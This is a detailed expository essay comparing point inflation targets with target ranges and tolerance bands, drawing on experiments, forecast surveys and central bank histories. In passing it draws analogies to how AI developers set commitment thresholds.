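Cornand and M'baye report that, with small shocks, inflation was significantly lower and steadier when the bank announced only the range, while output and interest rates were significantly steadier when it named 5%. They conclude that a bank should choose the range if it mainly wants low, stable inflation, and name the point if it also wants steady output and interest rates.

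The first half of that advice is odd, because the bank wanted 5% inflation and inflation averaged less than 5% in both treatments, so lower inflation was further from the goal. The average was 0.38 points below the target with the range and 0.25 points below with the named point. The simulated economy started with zero inflation, but that explains little of this gap. Average inflation was between 4% and 6% from the fifth period onwards in every treatment, and the medians, which a few early periods barely affect, were 4.65% with the range and 4.78% with the named point.

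Even a perfectly trusted central bank would have fallen slightly short of its target, because inflation in the experiment's equations settles at about 4.8%. Inflation had almost reached that level in the economies with a point target, but was still about 0.2 percentage points away in those with only a range.

The differences in average output and interest rates probably follow from the forecasts. Subjects who saw only the range gave slightly lower inflation forecasts, which made actual inflation lower. The bank responded with lower interest rates, which raised output further above its sustainable level.

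The differences in steadiness are tiny. With small shocks, naming the point changed each of the three standard deviations by 0.01. Cornand and M'baye say the steadier inflation under the range matches their simulations, but the simulations predicted steadier inflation with the point.

With large shocks, the two announcements gave almost the same results, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Cornand and M'baye suggest that the bank had too little control over the economy for its credibility to matter. They also think the economy was harder to stabilise because subjects tended to forecast from recent changes in inflation. This second explanation is weak, since the same forecasting rule fitted average forecasts best in all four treatments. A simpler possibility is that noise hid a small effect. Session averages varied enough that four sessions per announcement could not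 rule out a difference of 0.13 points, the size found in the small-shock treatments.

### How much weight the results can bear

The six people in a session all influenced the same inflation rate, so their forecasts were not independent of one another. Each treatment therefore provides only four independent observations. These are the average inflation rates in the small-shock sessions:

| Announcement | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
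|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6% only | 4.58% | 4.54% | 4.72% | 4.62% |
| 5% named | 4.80% | 4.37% | 4.99% | 4.85% |

Three of the four sessions with a named point came closer to 5% than any session with only a range. The fourth ended further from 5% than any other session.

Cornand and M'baye report a p-value of 0.0001 for the difference in inflation, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 experiments. Their test ranks the observations, and with four sessions in each group it cannot give a p-value below about 0.03, so they must have used many more observations, most likely the figures for each of the 60 periods. But consecutive periods are closely related, because output carries over from one to the next and people base their forecasts on recent inflation. The same test on the eight session averages gives a p-value of about 0.34.

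The results on steadiness are weaker still. Cornand and M'baye compare standard deviations of series averaged across sessions, and averaging cancels out some of the swings in individual sessions. When the standard deviation is measured within each session and then averaged, it is 0.29 for output with the range and 0.30 with the named point, and 0.41 and 0.46 for interest rates. On this measure, naming the point made neither output nor interest rates steadier. Most of the change comes from the one session in which inflation averaged 4.37%, which was also by far the most erratic.

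*Anchoring of Inflation Expectations*, whose own cross-country data also favour naming a number, cites the experiment as evidence that expectations converge faster when the target is a point than when it is a range. Cornand and M'baye say this about inflation in the small-shock treatments, and their graph of average inflation shows it. The median forecasts also fit, at 4.84%, 5.00% and 4.92% in three of the four sessions with a named point and between 4.58% and 4.77% in the sessions with only a range. But Cornand and M'baye did not test the speed of convergence, the fourth session contradicts the pattern, and nothing similar happened with large shocks. The claim is a reasonable reading of a graph, but it has little statistical support.

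The subjects' forecasts also suggest that the named point influenced them. Cornand and M'baye checked which simple forecasting rules fitted each subject, with some subjects fitting several. With small shocks, a rule based only on past inflation fitted 21 of the 24 subjects who saw just the range and 16 of the 24 who also saw the point. With large shocks, the numbers were 18 and 19. This is consistent with some people using the 5% point as a guide when shocks were small and going back to past inflation when they were large.

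The experiment's design also made it hard for the two announcements to have different effects. Anyone told "4% to 6%" can guess that the bank is aiming for 5%, and after a few periods everyone could see roughly where inflation was settling. A wider or lopsided interval might have left subjects less sure. Students in a 45-minute session also have less at stake than a union negotiating next year's pay.

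A larger limitation is that the central bank was a computer program. It could not break its word, relax inside the band or be tempted by extra output, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether a band makes a real institution less disciplined, which is the main worry about giving an AI developer a band instead of a precise threshold. Duffy and Heinemann studied temptation in the laboratory in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, using a repeated version of Barro and Gordon's game. They found that a central bank's concern for its reputation was a poor substitute for a binding commitment.

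A companion experiment, *Does inflation targeting matter?* (Cornand and M'Baye, 2018), compared announcing a target with not announcing one. When the bank cared only about inflation, the announcement made no difference. When it also cared about output, announcing the target made inflation, output and interest rates steadier without changing their average levels. This is why the experiment on bands and points used a bank with both goals. The announcement may have mattered only in the second case because people can work out what a bank with one goal wants by watching it, but have more trouble when it is balancing two.

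### Points and ranges in later experiments

Kostyshyna and Petersen (2025), in *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, tested the wording of a real target on the general public by surveying 5,082 Canadians in April and May 2020. On average, respondents expected inflation of 7.9% over the next year and thought the Bank of Canada's target was 6.7%, when it was 2%. About 635 randomly chosen people then read that the target was 2%, and another group of the same size read that it was 2% "with a range between 1% and 3%". A third group received no information.

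Compared with the group that received no information, the first group lowered its inflation forecasts by 0.22 percentage points and the second by 0.33, in estimates that give less weight to extreme answers. The extra effect of the range is small and only weakly significant. The range did not draw people away from the point. In each group, about 10% had forecast exactly 2% beforehand and about 23% did afterwards. The range also made no detectable difference to how uncertain people felt about future inflation. Six months later, neither group's forecasts differed detectably from those of the uninformed group.

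In Cornand and M'baye's Lyon experiment, all the subjects saw the interval and only half saw the point, whereas in the Canadian survey both groups saw the point and only one saw the interval. The survey therefore shows that adding a tolerance band to a point target does little harm to households' expectations, but it does not test a band without a point. The survey was much larger than the Lyon experiment, though its participants could not affect inflation and had nothing to gain from forecasting it accurately.

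Precision mattered more when Kostyshyna and Petersen told people about forecasts. Some respondents read that the Bank of Canada expected inflation of around 2%, and others also read that it had a 90% chance of being between 1.4% and 2.6%. Both versions lowered expectations at first, the one with the interval slightly more. After six months, expectations were still 0.56 points lower among those who had read only the single number. Among those who had also read the interval, they were 0.24 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

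Rholes and Petersen (2020) also found an advantage for single-number forecasts, in a laboratory economy driven by subjects' expectations like the one in Lyon. When the central bank added a density forecast, which shows how likely various outcomes are, subjects made larger forecast errors, felt less sure of their own forecasts and trusted the bank's projections less. But a forecast, unlike a target, describes what the bank expects to happen without committing it to anything.

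In the Canadian survey, the better form also depended on the reader. Young people and those with less education retained precise information better. People with a university degree retained information better when it included a range. Six months later, graduates who had received a target or forecast with a range expected inflation 1.2 points lower than those who had received only a number.

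## Forecast data from countries with different kinds of target

Professional forecasters predict inflation for a living, unlike students in a laboratory or households answering a survey, and the Consensus Economics surveys let economists compare their predictions across countries. Economists have used these surveys three times to find out which kind of target anchors expectations best, and got a different answer each time.

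Castelnuovo, Nicoletti-Altimari and Rodríguez-Palenzuela (2003), in *Definition of Price Stability, Range and Point Inflation Targets*, studied long-term inflation forecasts in 15 industrial countries from the early 1990s. They looked for two signs of good anchoring: long-term forecasts hardly moved, and they did not change when forecasters revised their short-term ones. Expectations were well anchored everywhere except Japan, with no visible difference between countries whose central banks had announced a point and those whose central banks had announced a range. Announcing a number at all did not clearly matter either, since American expectations were among the steadiest in the sample even though the United States, like Japan, had not announced one.

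The ranges in that study were narrow, which may be why they performed like point targets. Australia's was one percentage point wide, and those of Canada and New Zealand were two percentage points wide by the end of the period. Castelnuovo and colleagues thought it far from obvious that such narrow ranges would weaken anchoring. They also cite Lars Svensson's opposing argument that a range is a poor starting point for wage negotiators, who often argue over a few tenths of a percentage point.

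By 2021 there were many more years of data, and several countries had changed the form of their targets. Two economists working independently then found clear differences between the types of target. Ehrmann found that ranges generally anchor forecasts best, but Christoph Grosse-Steffen found in *Anchoring of Inflation Expectations* that they anchor forecasts worst.

### How closely forecasts follow current inflation

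Ehrmann set out to test the flexibility hypothesis, that an interval weakens anchoring, against the credibility-enhancement hypothesis, that it strengthens anchoring. In simplified form, he estimated this equation:

forecast for next year = a + b × latest inflation rate + error

b is called the pass-through. If b is 0.4 and inflation rises from 2% to 3%, forecasters raise their prediction for next year by 0.4 percentage points on average. If they trusted the target completely, b would be close to zero. Ehrmann let a and b differ between types of target. He also compared the three years before each country adopted a target with the years after inflation had settled near it. He used only forecasts made in July to avoid overlap, which left 359 observations from 20 economies.

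| Pass-through to next-year forecasts | Points | Tolerance bands | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All economies, before targeting | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.434 |
| All economies, under the target | 0.449 | 0.406 | 0.220 |
| Advanced economies, before targeting | 0.546 | 0.435 | 0.774 |
| Advanced economies, under the target | 0.317 | 0.356 | 0.217 |
| Emerging economies, before targeting | 0.826 | 0.523 | 0.404 |
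| Emerging economies, under the target | 0.286 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

These figures come from Ehrmann's April 2021 discussion paper. Ehrmann's article in the *Journal of International Economics*, published later that year, reaches the same conclusions.

Across all 20 economies, pass-through under ranges was about half as large as under points or bands. Ehrmann concludes that the evidence refutes the flexibility hypothesis. But the countries that chose ranges already had lower pass-through before they adopted a target. After adoption, pass-through fell by about the same amount under all three types of target (0.25 for points, 0.22 for bands and 0.21 for ranges).

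The best evidence for ranges comes from the advanced economies, where countries that adopted ranges started with the highest pass-through and ended with the lowest. In emerging economies, pass-through fell most under point targets. Within each group, the final gap between ranges and points is statistically significant for current-year forecasts but not for next-year forecasts.

Oddly, pass-through under point targets is 0.449 for all economies together but only about 0.3 within each group. The likely reason is that the equation compares countries with one another as well as over time. Suppose one country aims for 2% inflation and another for 6%, both always hit their targets, and everyone expects them to. Inflation and forecasts would both be four percentage points higher in the second country, so the equation would show complete pass-through even though expectations were perfectly anchored.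 This problem is probably worst for point targets, which varied most, from 1% to 15%.

Ehrmann repeated the test without periods when countries were steadily lowering their targets. Pass-through under points then fell to 0.362, below the 0.419 for bands, while the figure for ranges stayed at 0.220. Ranges still had the lowest pass-through, but bands lost their small advantage over points.

### What happens after repeated misses

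When inflation is close to target, forecasters who trust the target and forecasters who copy the latest figure will make similar predictions. Ehrmann therefore looked separately at cases in which inflation had been off target for at least six of the previous twelve months. Off target meant outside the interval for bands and ranges, and more than one percentage point away for point targets.

| Pass-through to next-year forecasts | Points | Tolerance bands | Ranges |
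|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies, inflation mostly near target | 0.207 | 0.305 | 0.334 |
| Advanced economies, after repeated misses | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.146 |
| Emerging economies, inflation mostly near target | 0.455 | 0.537 | 0.273 |
| Emerging economies, after repeated misses | 0.162 | 0.330 | 0.171 |

In advanced economies with point targets, pass-through rose by 65% after repeated misses. Ehrmann takes this as a sign that large, repeated misses seriously damage a point target's credibility. But the percentage is so large partly because pass-through had been very low before the misses. Afterwards, pass-through was about the same under point targets as under tolerance bands. In emerging economies, point targets did slightly better than ranges.

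The results for ranges fit the credibility-enhancement hypothesis less well than they first appear to. Under this hypothesis, a range helps because the bank usually keeps inflation inside it, so ranges should do best then. In advanced economies, however, ranges had an advantage only after inflation had been outside them. Central banks there may have already built up enough trust to survive some misses. Or forecasters may have expected a bank to respond more forcefully once inflation had left its range, and so given less weight to the latest figure.

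Ehrmann also measured how much forecasters disagreed, since they would all predict the target if they fully trusted it. He used the width of the interval containing the middle half of the forecasts. In advanced economies, the type of target made little difference to this width. In emerging economies, repeated misses widened the interval for next-year forecasts by 0.15 percentage points under ranges, compared with 0.07 under bands and 0.04 under points. After these misses, the interval was 0.24 points wider under ranges than under points. Ehrmann concludes that missing a range is particularly harmful to credibility in emerging economies.

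That conclusion rests on very few countries, because the only emerging economies with ranges in his data are Thailand, the Philippines and Poland. Thailand alone accounts for 178 of the 286 months in which such a range was in force. After misses, forecasters did disagree significantly more under ranges than under point targets, but the widening of 0.15 points is not itself statistically significant.

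### How many forecasts are on target

Grosse-Steffen looked at longer-term forecasts, for two to six years ahead. By then, today's shocks should have worn off, so a trusted target should be the best available prediction of inflation. For 29 countries, he estimated the share of forecasts within 0.1 percentage points of the target, or of the midpoint if the target was a range.

Consensus Economics releases only the average, standard deviation, highest and lowest of its long-term forecasts, so Grosse-Steffen fitted a curve to those figures and calculated the share from the curve. He checked the method on next-year forecasts, for which he had the individual answers. The true share averaged 17% and his method gave about 12%, but the two measures moved closely together.

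By this strict standard, on average only 15% of two-year-ahead forecasts and 27% of six-year-ahead forecasts were on target. The share was higher when the central bank named a single number to aim for. The table compares pure ranges with points and with what Grosse-Steffen calls hybrids, which are points with a tolerance band or ranges with an emphasised midpoint.

| Forecast horizon | Hybrids: extra share on target, compared with ranges | Points: extra share on target, compared with ranges |
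|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| 3 years | 16 | 11 |
| 4 years | 17 | 15 |
| 5 years | 18 | 16 |
| 6 years | 15 | 22 |

These differences are large, given that the average share is between 15% and 27%. Grosse-Steffen describes hybrids and points as equally good, but in his estimates hybrids did significantly better at the three-year horizon and points did significantly better at the six-year horizon.

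Another of his comparisons suggests that having a numerical target does not by itself put more forecasts on target. Central banks with numerical targets of any kind had no larger share of forecasts on target than banks that only defined price stability, as the European Central Bank did when it aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%". Naming a single number raised the share by 7 to 9 percentage points, while naming a range or band lowered it by 5 to 11 points, though not all of those reductions are statistically significant. The cases without a numerical target came only from the euro area, Japan and the United States.

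Forecasts under hybrids were also lower overall. Six years ahead, the share of forecasts that were too high was 33 percentage points smaller under hybrids than under ranges. Less than half of that difference was matched by a larger share of forecasts on target, and the rest by a larger share that were too low. Under point targets, fewer forecasts were too high and fewer were too low than under ranges, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

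Grosse-Steffen then examined long misses, using deviations from target over the previous five years. No type of target was significantly better during these misses at keeping forecasts within 0.1 points of the goal. The types differed in how many of the remaining forecasts were on the same side of the target as the miss. His estimates imply that if inflation had been about 1.2 percentage points below target for five years, instead of on target, the share of six-year forecasts below target would rise by about 16 percentage points under a range and 9 under a hybrid. Under a point target, it would fall by 9.

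That fall is hard to take literally, because years of low inflation should not make forecasters less likely to predict low inflation. It is safer to conclude that point targets limited the drift best. After long periods of high inflation, both point and hybrid targets limited the share of forecasts that were too high at a four-year horizon, but the effect was not statistically significant at six years. Grosse-Steffen calls these results evidence about extreme forecasts, although his measure counts every forecast more than 0.1 percentage points from the target.

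### How both findings can be true

Ehrmann measured whether forecasts move when inflation moves, while Grosse-Steffen measured whether they are close to the target. An invented example shows how the two tests can give different results. Country A has a target range of 1% to 3%, and country B has a point target of 2%.

| Latest inflation | Average forecast in country A | Average forecast in country B |
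|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Forecasts in country A do not respond to current inflation, so pass-through is zero. In country B it is 0.1, so A would rank first on Ehrmann's test. But A's average forecast is never within 0.1 points of 2%, while B's is that close in two cases out of three, so B would rank first on Grosse-Steffen's test. Outsiders could similarly be confident that an AI developer will not change its plans under pressure, but still expect it to act at a different level of capability from the one it announced.

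Both tests can also mislead. If country A's bank has no preferred number, a steady forecast of 2.6% shows complete trust in the range, yet Grosse-Steffen's method counts it as a failure. His test therefore favours targets that name a number, because it measures ranges against a midpoint that their banks may never have promised to reach. In Ehrmann's test, low pass-through could reflect short-lived shocks rather than trust in the central bank. If inflation jumps because of a bad harvest, forecasters may expect it to fall back within a year whatever they think of the bank.

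The difference in horizon also matters, because forecasters may doubt that a bank can bring inflation back to 2% by next year but still trust it to do so within six years. Grosse-Steffen regards Ehrmann's findings as complementary to his own for these reasons, and adds that the two studies cover different countries and years.

### Whether the form of the target caused the differences

Countries did not adopt their types of target at random, so other differences between them could explain the results. One possible explanation is that inflation was more stable under some types, but Ehrmann tested this and found no significant difference. His estimates imply that, once inflation had settled, it was more than one percentage point from the target (or the midpoint) in about 39% of months under point targets, 50% under bands and 41% under ranges. Countries also differ in their institutions, economies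 and central bank histories, and his main equation does not remove those differences.

Grosse-Steffen's equations remove constant differences between countries. In effect, he compares each country with itself before and after it changed the form of its target, so countries that never changed provide almost no evidence about the effect of the form. By his classification, only five countries had a pure range for part of the period and something else for the rest: Colombia, the Czech Republic, New Zealand, South Korea and Thailand. The evidence against ranges therefore comes from far fewer than 29 countries.

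Some of the five changed other things at the same time. Grosse-Steffen dates Colombia's switch from a range to a tolerance band to January 2010, the same month he considers its target to have become stable. Long-term forecasts might have moved closer to the target just because it was stable. According to Ehrmann's list, Thailand replaced a range of 0.5% to 3% with a target of 2.5% in 2015. The old midpoint was 1.75%, so only forecasts between 1.65% and 1.85% would have counted as on target, and forecasters who prefer round numbers would have missed it.

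The comparison between points and ranges is even weaker. Only South Korea had both a pure range and a plain point during the period, and when it switched from the range to the point in 2016, it also lowered its goal from 2.5–3.5% to 2%. The other evidence on points is indirect and comes from countries such as Sweden and Hungary that moved between points and tolerance bands.

The economists also disagree about how to classify some countries. Castelnuovo and colleagues describe Norway's target as a point with a margin of one percentage point on each side, while Ehrmann counts it as a plain point. More importantly, Ehrmann counts Canada's target as a range, while Grosse-Steffen counts it as a hybrid. A 2001 Bank of Canada passage that Castelnuovo and colleagues quote supports Grosse-Steffen's choice. In it, the Bank wrote that its range was not "a measure of the indifference of the Bank as to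 the outcome".

This disagreement affects Ehrmann's best evidence for ranges. His data contain 1,200 months in which an advanced economy had a range. Of these, 350 come from Canada and 98 from New Zealand after 2011, both of which Grosse-Steffen counts as hybrids. By that classification, more than a third of the evidence for ranges in advanced economies comes from banks that had told people which number they wanted. If the classification is right, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and part of the success Ehrmann attributes to ranges is due to intervals with a preferred number inside them.

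### The inflation surge after 2020

Both studies use data that end in early 2020, just before the largest test of inflation targets since central banks introduced them. Grosse-Steffen's data contain few long periods of high inflation in advanced economies. On his measure, past overshooting was on average about eleven times as large in emerging economies as in advanced ones, so his findings about overshooting come mostly from emerging economies.

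Bundick, Smith and Van der Meer (2024), in *Maintaining the Anchor*, used financial markets to study nine advanced economies during the surge: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. When statisticians publish an inflation figure that surprises investors, the news should not affect what investors expect many years ahead if they trust the central bank. The test is based on this relationship:

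change in long-term expected inflation = δ × (published inflation − inflation that forecasters had predicted)

If expectations are perfectly anchored, δ is zero. Nobody can observe long-term expectations from day to day, so Bundick and colleagues used market interest rates for periods far in the future. These should rise if investors start to expect more inflation in those periods. They first tested the method on a simulated economy in which δ rose from zero to 0.29, a value in line with earlier evidence. The method detected the change even though only 33 observations followed it.

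Inflation in the nine economies peaked at between 3.4% in Switzerland and 10.2% in Sweden. Even so, long-term expectations were as well anchored after the pandemic as before, and better anchored in some countries. Bundick and colleagues conclude that it made no difference whether the central bank had a point target or a range.

This is the most relevant evidence on large breaches, but it cannot show which form of target is best because every country passed the test. All nine central banks also had a numerical target near 2%, and the study leaves out emerging economies, where Ehrmann found the most damage from missed ranges. Market interest rates reflect more than expected inflation, although this matters less just after an inflation announcement.

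Imam and Poghosyan (2025) describe the post-COVID inflation surge as a cost shock that reached countries at the same time through energy, food and transport. Their later study of many countries, *Understanding the Post-COVID Inflation Surge* (2026), found that energy prices had a larger effect on overall inflation after the pandemic, particularly in emerging economies and in countries without inflation targets. This suggests that having a target may have helped, but it doesn't show how a target should be specified. Nobody appears to have repeated Ehrmann's or Grosse-Steffen's comparison with data from the surge.

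Bundick and colleagues also examined how investors expected central banks to respond to inflation. After August 2020, investors thought that most of the nine banks had become less responsive. As inflation climbed further above target, they came to expect a much stronger response. This change plausibly explains why banks with different kinds of target did equally well, though the study does not prove that it kept expectations anchored. Once inflation was so high that every bank had clearly missed its target, investors could judge the banks by their response.

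## How central banks have used, missed and changed their bands

Economists who distrust tolerance bands fear that a central bank will do less to control inflation whenever it is inside the band. Milani (2025), in *Inflation Tolerance Bands and Private Sector Beliefs*, used data from the early 1990s to 2024 to check whether the central banks of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden have done this. On average, they don't seem to have. But an average over three decades can hide a slow drift towards one edge of a band, or a decision to move the edge, and the histories of individual targets are better evidence of those changes.

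### How strongly banks respond inside and outside the band

Milani assumed that each bank sets its interest rate by this rule:

interest rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + (1 − ρ) × (χ × inflation + χy × output) + surprise

Here χ measures how strongly the bank responds to inflation, on the same scale Le Bihan and colleagues used. It can take one value inside the band and another outside. χy measures how strongly the bank responds to output, and ρ measures how gradually it acts. Milani found values of ρ above 0.9, so these banks make less than a tenth of the eventual change in the first quarter.

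The rule is part of a New Keynesian model in which people do not know exactly how the economy works. They re-estimate simple forecasting equations every quarter, and waves of optimism or pessimism also move their forecasts. Milani fitted the model to actual inflation, growth and interest rates, and to surveys of what people expected them to be. The fitting method was Bayesian: it starts with a guess about each unknown number and revises it to fit the data. The starting guess for χ was 1.5 both inside and outside the band, with a 95% chance of being between about 1.0 and 2.0.

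| Country | χ inside the band (95% interval) | χ outside the band (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.49 (1.01 to 1.98) | 1.28 (0.80 to 1.78) |
| Canada | 1.80 (1.36 to 2.25) | 0.99 (0.52 to 1.52) |
| New Zealand | 1.57 (1.06 to 2.07) | 1.52 (1.06 to 1.97) |
| Sweden | 1.70 (1.10 to 2.12) | 1.26 (0.75 to 1.82) |

All four estimates inside the band are well above 1. Le Bihan and colleagues showed that inflation can become self-fulfilling when the response is below that level. Surprisingly, the banks seem to respond less once inflation has left the band. Milani suggests that they often expect such inflation to fade on its own, for example when a jump in oil prices caused it. To test this, Milani re-estimated the model, assuming that banks respond to expected inflation instead of current inflation. The response was then slightly stronger outside the band than inside it in three countries,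 and much stronger in Australia (1.50 compared with 1.07). This supports the explanation, but it also puts Australia's response inside the band only just above 1.

The data provide less evidence about the response inside the band than the table suggests. Australia's interval of 1.01 to 1.98 is almost identical to the one in the starting guess, so three decades of data hardly changed it. The same is nearly true of New Zealand. The estimate of Canada's weak response outside its band moved furthest from the starting guess, which makes it the best-supported number in the table.

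Milani also tested whether people form expectations as if the edge of the band mattered. A version of the model in which people used separate forecasting equations for periods inside and outside the band fitted the data worse in all four countries. In another test, people's estimated beliefs about the bank's response did not change detectably when inflation crossed the edge. This test is weak because people in the model revise their beliefs so slowly that a sudden change was almost impossible.

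Milani notes that all four central banks have been largely successful and that results could differ in emerging economies. The model treats tolerance bands and target ranges as the same thing. It also measures each country's inflation from one constant level, even though New Zealand's target moved several times, so it cannot show whether a bank aimed for the middle or an edge of its band.

### New Zealand: a range that moved up

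New Zealand's finance minister and central bank governor used to set the inflation target in a signed contract, the Policy Targets Agreement. These were the main versions, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*:

| Year | Target | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0% to 2%, by December 1992 | 1% |
| 1996 | 0% to 3% | 1.5% |
| 2002 | 1% to 3% | 2% |
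| 2012 | 1% to 3%, with a focus on 2% | 2% |

Inflation fell into the first range in 1991 and stayed there until June 1995, when bad weather raised the price of fruit and vegetables and inflation reached 2.2%. McDermott and Williams (2018), in *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, report that it stayed at or slightly above the top of the range for the next few years. They say the Reserve Bank had been slow to notice how fast the economy was speeding up in 1992 and 1993. The Bank concluded that it could probably keep inflation inside such a narrow range only by making output very unstable. Its officials began to say that they would always aim for the range but could not keep inflation inside it every quarter.

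Inflation did drift to the ceiling, and a new coalition government then raised the ceiling to 3% at the end of 1996. The Bank accepted the change but had not asked for it, according to *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (2016), a post on the blog Croaking Cassandra by a former senior official at the Bank.

In 2002 the government and the Reserve Bank raised the floor of the range, which narrowed it, as the Bank says, but also lifted the middle from 1.5% to 2%. Politicians and industry representatives had complained that a low target and aggressive policy were holding back growth, and the former official attributes the change to "politics". The Bank found no clear evidence that growth would be better or worse with 2% inflation than with 1.5%.

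McDermott and Williams cite research showing that long-run inflation expectations rose immediately after the 2002 change. The old range had already allowed inflation of 2%, so people probably based their expectations on the middle of the range, or on the government's evident willingness to accept more inflation.

The wording of the target also became looser in 2002. The 1999 agreement (Scoop, *POLICY TARGETS AGREEMENT*) defines the target as 12-monthly price increases of between 0% and 3%. The 2002 agreement (Scoop, *New Reserve Bank Policy Targets Agreement*) instead requires future inflation to be between 1% and 3% "on average over the medium term". Inflation of 3.4% over 12 months was clearly outside the 1999 target, although that agreement allowed for unusual events. Under the 2002 wording, lower inflation in later years could make up for it, and "medium term" had no fixed length.

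In 2012 the agreement named 2% as the focus. The Reserve Bank explained that without a midpoint, expectations "may float to either end" of the range. It says it was already aiming for 2% in practice, but that writing the number down anchored expectations more firmly. It gives no figures for this effect. The claim fits Grosse-Steffen's finding that forecasts are closer to target when the bank names a number. However, that finding is not independent confirmation, because New Zealand is one of only five countries that provide most of Grosse-Steffen's evidence against pure ranges.

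### Sweden: a band removed and replaced

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has had a 2% inflation target since 1995. According to Milani, it had a tolerance band of 1% to 3% until 2010, when it dropped the band, and it adopted a 1% to 3% band again in 2017.

The new band was as wide as the old one but had a different meaning. The Riksbank called it a variation band and explained in 2017, in a passage Milani quotes, that monetary policy "is not able to steer inflation in detail". According to Ehrmann, a bank uses this type of band to tell people where it expects inflation to be most of the time, not which misses it will accept. Riksbank officials have explained at press conferences that they still aim for 2% when inflation is between 1% and 3%.

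Milani's estimates give no sign that either band made the Riksbank respond less to inflation. Its response to inflation was 1.70 inside the band and 1.53 in the years without one, a difference well within the margin of error. A simpler model without the band fitted the Swedish data better. But the Swedish data cannot show whether naming a point corrects drift inside a range, because the Riksbank named 2% throughout.

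### South Africa: from the top of a range to a point near the bottom

South Africa is a better test because for many years it had a wide target range, 3% to 6%, with no official point target inside it. In the years before 2017, people generally expected inflation to be close to the 6% ceiling. The South African Reserve Bank then began to stress that it wanted inflation near 4.5%, the middle of the range, and expectations moved down towards 4.5% over the next few years. Inflation was also falling, so the new emphasis may not explain all of the change in expectations.

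In July 2025 the Reserve Bank went further and announced it would aim for 3%, the bottom of the range. The government made this the official target that November and added the one-point tolerance band. The same range had therefore been compatible with expectations near 6% and with preferences for both 4.5% and 3%.

The results so far are mixed. Average expectations for South African inflation two years ahead rose from 3.6% to 3.9% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bloomberg, *Inflation expectations rise before South Africa rate decision*, 2026). Bizcommunity's *South African inflation expectations jump in second quarter on oil price shock* attributes the rise to higher oil prices during the Iran war. By the third quarter, people still expected 4.4% inflation for 2026 but had lowered their forecasts for 2027 and 2028 (Bizcommunity, *South African inflation expectations stabilise in third quarter*).

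*South Africa's Central Bank Eyes 3% in 2028* (Diarra, 2026) reports that inflation was 4.5% in September 2026 and that Lesetja Kganyago, the Reserve Bank's governor, expects it to reach 3% only in 2028. The Reserve Bank was aiming for 4.5% two years earlier, but that rate is now half a point above the tolerance band. Two-year inflation expectations are 3.9%, which is below the old midpoint and suggests that the new target has had some influence, but is also very close to the top of the new band. A single year that included an oil shock is too short a test of whether people will come to expect 3%.

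### What happens after a miss

In Mishkin and Westelius's model, an inflation band can discipline a central bank because the bank faces bad consequences when inflation moves outside it, but in practice those consequences have been mild.

In Britain, inflation rose above 3% in August 2021 and stayed there until spring 2024. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, therefore had to write to the finance minister about every three months. The letters made the Bank's explanations public, but there was no further penalty, and Bailey remained governor.

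New Zealand's original law was much tougher on paper. The governor alone decided interest rates and could lose the job for "inadequate performance" in meeting the target, but no governor has lost the job for missing it. When inflation rose above the ceiling in 1995, the governor, Don Brash, stayed in office until he resigned in 2002.

One reason is how officials read the law, which required the Reserve Bank's board to keep the governor's performance under constant review. A 2015 article in the Reserve Bank's *Bulletin*, available on interest.co.nz, points out that this clause does not mention current or past inflation, while the target refers to future inflation. It concludes that the board must judge whether current policy is likely to meet the target. On this reading, a governor can miss the target for years and still be performing adequately, as long as each decision looked reasonable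 at the time.

That is fair to a governor who faces an unforeseeable shock, but it makes failure very hard to prove. In November 2022, with inflation above 7%, the government reappointed the governor, Adrian Orr. By then a committee set interest rates, which made it harder to hold one person responsible. New Zealand's governors had little reason to fear the threat, though a threat can deter people without being carried out.

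### Canada's surge and its scheduled reviews

Canada has no comparable threat, but its government and central bank review the target every five years. The system faced its hardest test after 2020. Briganti, Kostyshyna and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Evidence on the Resiliency of Flexible Inflation Targeting*, describe what happened:

- Inflation reached 3%, the top of the band, by April 2021.
- The Bank of Canada kept its interest rate at 0.25% until March 2022, then raised it to 4.5% by January 2023.
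- Inflation peaked at 8.1% in 2022 and fell to 2.8% by June 2023.

Inflation returned to 2% in the summer of 2024, according to the Bank of Canada's *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework*. The Bank normally aims to correct a miss within six to eight quarters. Inflation was back inside the band five quarters after the first rate rise. It reached 2% more than two years after that rise, and more than three years after it had reached the top of the band.

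Almost a year passed after inflation crossed the edge of the band before the Bank raised its rate, so the crossing itself did not trigger action. This fits Milani's estimate that the Bank responded weakly when inflation was outside the band. Briganti and colleagues cite models that could be used to defend or criticise the delay. In one, the best policy is to ignore supply shocks until their total passes a certain amount, and then respond very aggressively. In another, acting early matters more than acting forcefully, because expectations drift while the bank waits.

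Canadians' inflation expectations did not drift far. Households' forecasts for the following year rose and then fell, while their median forecast for five years ahead remained stable. Briganti and colleagues, most of whom work for the Bank of Canada, credit the Bank's long record of low inflation and its clear communication. But when the Bank held meetings in 11 cities in 2025, many people did not believe the official inflation figures because prices in the shops were still so high.

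The latest review took several years, but the Bank of Canada never seriously considered changing the 2% target. Governor Tiff Macklem ruled that out in August 2025, saying "Now is not the time to question the target", according to Wealth Professional's *Macklem says 2% target will guide Bank of Canada through uncertainty*. Many of the organisations and experts the Bank consulted agreed, and warned that raising the target soon after a surge in inflation could badly damage the Bank's credibility. The review focused on how to respond to supply shocks, measure underlying inflation and deal with housing costs.

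The government and the Bank of Canada (2026) announced the result on 5 November 2026 and left both the target and the band unchanged. They did so even though inflation had risen to 3.1% in September, just above the band, and the Bank had raised its interest rate on 28 October for the first time in more than three years (The Canadian Press, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*, 2026). In New Zealand in 1996, by contrast, the government raised the ceiling while inflation was pressing against it.

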